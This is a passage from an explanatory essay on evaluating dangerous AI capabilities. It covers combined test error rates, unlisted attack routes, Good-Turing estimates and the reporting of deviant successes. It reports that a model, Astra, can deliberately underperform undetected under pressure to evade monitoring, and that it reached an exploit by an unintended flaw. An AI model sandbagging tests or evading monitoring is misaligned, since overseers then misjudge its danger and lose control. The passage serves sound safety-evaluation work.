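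A developer can also compare a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This is reasonable evidence if the two models have similar strengths. But a model that is no better overall could still be much better at one substitute capability, such as persuasion.

### How test errors add up

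To rule out a harm, an evaluator has to find one minimal requirement that the system doesn't meet at all. The invented intrusion requires "(A or B or C) and D", so showing that the agent lacks D, the ability to move through the network, is enough. Otherwise, the evaluator has to show that the agent lacks all three alternatives, which are exploit writing (A), the use of found credentials (B) and persuasion (C).

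Failing one capability test rules out harm only if every route to that harm requires the model to have that capability. Goemans and colleagues test separately for finding software flaws and for exploiting them, and they consider the tests adequate if failing either one would remove the concern. Failing either one would do so if an attacker needs the model for both steps. But an attacker who reads about a published flaw needs help only with exploiting it, and a model that can't find flaws could still provide that help.

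The form of the requirement also determines which test errors matter most. Suppose each component test has a 5% chance of missing a capability the system has and a 10% chance of reporting one it lacks, and that the errors are independent. If the harm requires both A and B, the evaluator clears any system that fails at least one test. A system with both capabilities passes both tests with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the evaluator wrongly clears it 9.75% of the time.

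If the harm requires at least one of the capabilities A, B and C, the evaluator clears only systems that fail all three tests. If a system with none of these capabilities has a 90% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, it fails all three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The evaluator therefore wrongly flags it 27.1% of the time.

| | Harm needs A and B | Harm needs A, B or C |
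|---|---|---|
| Systems that the evaluator clears | Those that fail at least one of two tests | Those that fail all three tests |
| Chance of clearing a dangerous system | 9.75% if it has both capabilities | 4.05% if it has exactly one |
| Chance of flagging a harmless system | 1% if it has neither capability | 27.1% if it has none |

When a harm requires every capability on a list and one failed test is enough to clear a system, each extra capability tested gives the developer another chance to clear a dangerous system by mistake. If the harm required ten capabilities and each test independently missed a capability 5% of the time, the developer would clear a system that had all ten about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer can avoid this by choosing the most reliable test beforehand and relying on it alone.

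When any one of several capabilities is enough for harm, the main problem is false alarms. The evaluator can reduce them by counting a capability as present only when the system passes two independent tests for it. The rate of false alarms then falls from 27.1% to about 3%, but the chance of missing a given capability rises from 5% to 9.75%.

Evaluators can also decide how to score doubtful answers. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests, which makes missing a dangerous capability less likely but false alarms more likely. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% threshold.

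These percentages all assume independent errors, but errors in capability tests often have a common cause, such as a small budget. Suppose a system has A, B and C. If the errors were independent, the system would fail all three tests about once in 8,000 (0.05³). If a single cause produced every miss, the system would fail all three 5% of the time, 400 times as often. Deliberate underperformance is the worst case, because the system could choose to fail every test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately underperform undetected in tests where OpenAI pushes it to evade monitoring, although that doesn't show it does so unprompted.

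### Routes that are not on the list

Better component tests don't help with a route that nobody has listed. An agent that lacks A, B and C but can get into the network in some fourth way will fail all three tests 72.9% of the time, the same rate as a harmless agent. If the evaluator eliminated false alarms, the agent would fail all three every time.

The lists used in real assessments are based partly on judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes using published work, case studies, expert surveys and internal opinion to develop scenarios for biological, chemical and nuclear harm. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

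A test's scoring can also hide a new route. In one task from ExploitBench, a hacking test, OpenAI gave Astra a description of a known flaw in a browser component. Astra couldn't turn it into a working exploit, so it recalled a different flaw and used that to run its own code. ExploitBench gives full credit for this. Another test, ExploitGym, counts a success only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

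ExploitGym's rule makes sense for measuring one skill, but an evaluator who wants to rule out harm needs to record the other successes separately. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA past gene synthesis companies' screening. The scoring may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Evaluators can estimate how often agents succeed by routes nobody has seen yet. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If N is the number of observations and n₁ is the number of types observed exactly once, then the estimated probability that the next observation will be of a new type is

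n₁ / N

This works because we can treat each observation in turn as the most recent and check whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing only if the observation is the sole one of its type, so the share of such observations shows how often the most recent one would have been of a new type.

In the invented data, agents got in with exploits in 36 successes, with credentials in 2 and through persuasion in 1, so N is 39. Persuasion is the only route seen exactly once, so n₁ is 1. The team can expect about 1 in 39 further successes, or 2.6%, to use a route it hasn't seen. Since agents succeeded in 39 of 200 runs, about one further run in 200 would succeed by an unseen route.

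The estimate is very imprecise because it rests on so few rare cases. If the persuasion run had failed, the estimate would have been 0 out of 38, which is far too reassuring. If one of the two runs with credentials had failed instead, two routes would have appeared only once, and the estimate would have doubled to 2 out of 38.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a route. One of the agents with credentials found a password in a backup script, and the other found an access key in a public code repository. If the team treated these as separate routes, three routes would have been seen once, and the estimate would be 3 in 39, or 7.7%. The categories should match the component tests. If the test for B involves only passwords, the access key belongs in its own category.

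The most serious limitation is that the estimate applies only to further successes from the same mix of agents, tools and networks. A new model may be good at something that earlier ones couldn't do, and a new tool can open a route that didn't exist before. New defences also change the mix. Credentials accounted for 2 of 39 successes before the team patched the software flaws and made the help desk refuse every request, and for all 12 afterwards.

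Attackers choose their routes deliberately, so a route that agents rarely find on their own could become the most common one as soon as somebody publishes it.

### Closing the known routes and searching again

An inability argument is about agents that lack the known capabilities, but most runs on the original network show what agents do when exploits are available. The team can learn more about unseen routes by closing the known ones and searching again, because agents then can't succeed in the usual way.

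Suppose agents take an unseen route in one run out of 200 on the original network. The team would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If agents with nothing else to try found the same route in one run out of ten, 29 runs would be enough.

The team's 50 failed runs without exploits, credentials or a cooperative help desk are better evidence than the Good-Turing estimate, but only for the model it used. To make the search more demanding, the team can add other models, larger budgets and human experts paid for each new route they find. If the search finds a new route, the team blocks it too and restarts its count of failed attempts. It can stop when the count reaches a number it chose in advance.

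This gives some support to Clymer and colleagues' sixth claim, that the red team is good enough compared with the attackers. It can't prove the claim, because real attackers may have time or information that the searchers lack. The search must also start again when the model, its tools or the defences change substantially.

### What to report about a deviant success

A deviant success is useful to other evaluators only if they can tell which claim it contradicts and how strongly. A report on one should state:

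- the exact wording of the claim, including the systems and settings it covers
- the model, its tools, its budget and any safeguards that the evaluators switched off
- what harm occurred in the simulation, and how the evaluators confirmed it
- whether the agent lacked the capability or only didn't use it, with the result and estimated miss rate of the component test
- the route, the evidence for each step, and the explanations that remain possible
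- how many runs the evaluators made and read, how many successes they found with and without the capability, and how often reruns succeeded
- which safety arguments depended on the claim, and what has changed as a result.

In its account of Astra's alternative exploit, OpenAI identifies both flaws and says the model probably remembered an old vulnerability from its training. But OpenAI presents the case as an example and doesn't give the number of similar runs, so readers can't judge how common such successes are.

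Some details of a deviant success could help attackers, so a report can name the general kind of route in public and give the full transcript only to independent reviewers. OpenAI similarly withheld the product names and the workings of the exploits when it described how Astra had found new flaws in a browser and an operating system. Goemans and colleagues recommend independent review of the transcripts for all the tests behind an inability argument.

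### When one case should change a decision

Evaluators often have to act before they know what a deviant success means. Let p be the probability that the route is real, L the loss to expect if it is real and the developer does nothing, and c the cost of a precaution that would prevent the loss. The precaution is worth taking if

p × L > c

or, equivalently, if p is greater than c / L. When the possible loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution, a probability of just over 1% is enough.

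Suppose the imaginary team had advised a company that it could safely release a model because the model can't write exploits. Delaying the release by a month would cost $1 million, cancelling it would cost $25 million, and the expected loss if attackers can get in with credentials is $50 million. If p is the probability that they can, the company should delay if p is above 2% and cancel if it is above 50%, unless some cheaper measure would also prevent the loss.

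Before the team traced the first deviant run, the sceptic thought a missed exploit was ten times as likely as credentials to explain it. If those are the only two explanations, the probability of credentials, p, is about 9%. Even at that probability, the company should delay the release at once, but not cancel it. After the tracing, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of credentials and p is about 96%, which justifies a lasting change.

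In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its model Astra. It acted on that possibility by strengthening its internal safeguards and pausing work that didn't meet them. By the time it released Astra in September, it had concluded that the model did reach the Critical level.

Under the rule, a large enough L justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely the danger. This is a problem when both p and L are guesses, but it is less serious for a short delay, during which evaluators can replace the guess about p with evidence from reruns and replays. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, as Goemans and colleagues point out, so it is better to agree on the thresholds before an awkward case appears. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting lower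 acceptable probabilities for worse outcomes and letting auditors revoke approvals when new evidence contradicts the safety case.

A success without the capability thought necessary matters less if the decision never depended on the model lacking that capability. If a developer already assumes that its model can help with intrusions and relies on safeguards, finding another route doesn't change that assumption. The route may still expose a gap in the safeguards, since a filter that blocks exploit writing won't necessarily stop an agent from logging in with a password it found.

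The threshold should be lowest for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. A company should explain a deviant success before publishing, even if the same case would justify only closer monitoring of a model that it runs on its own servers and can restrict later.
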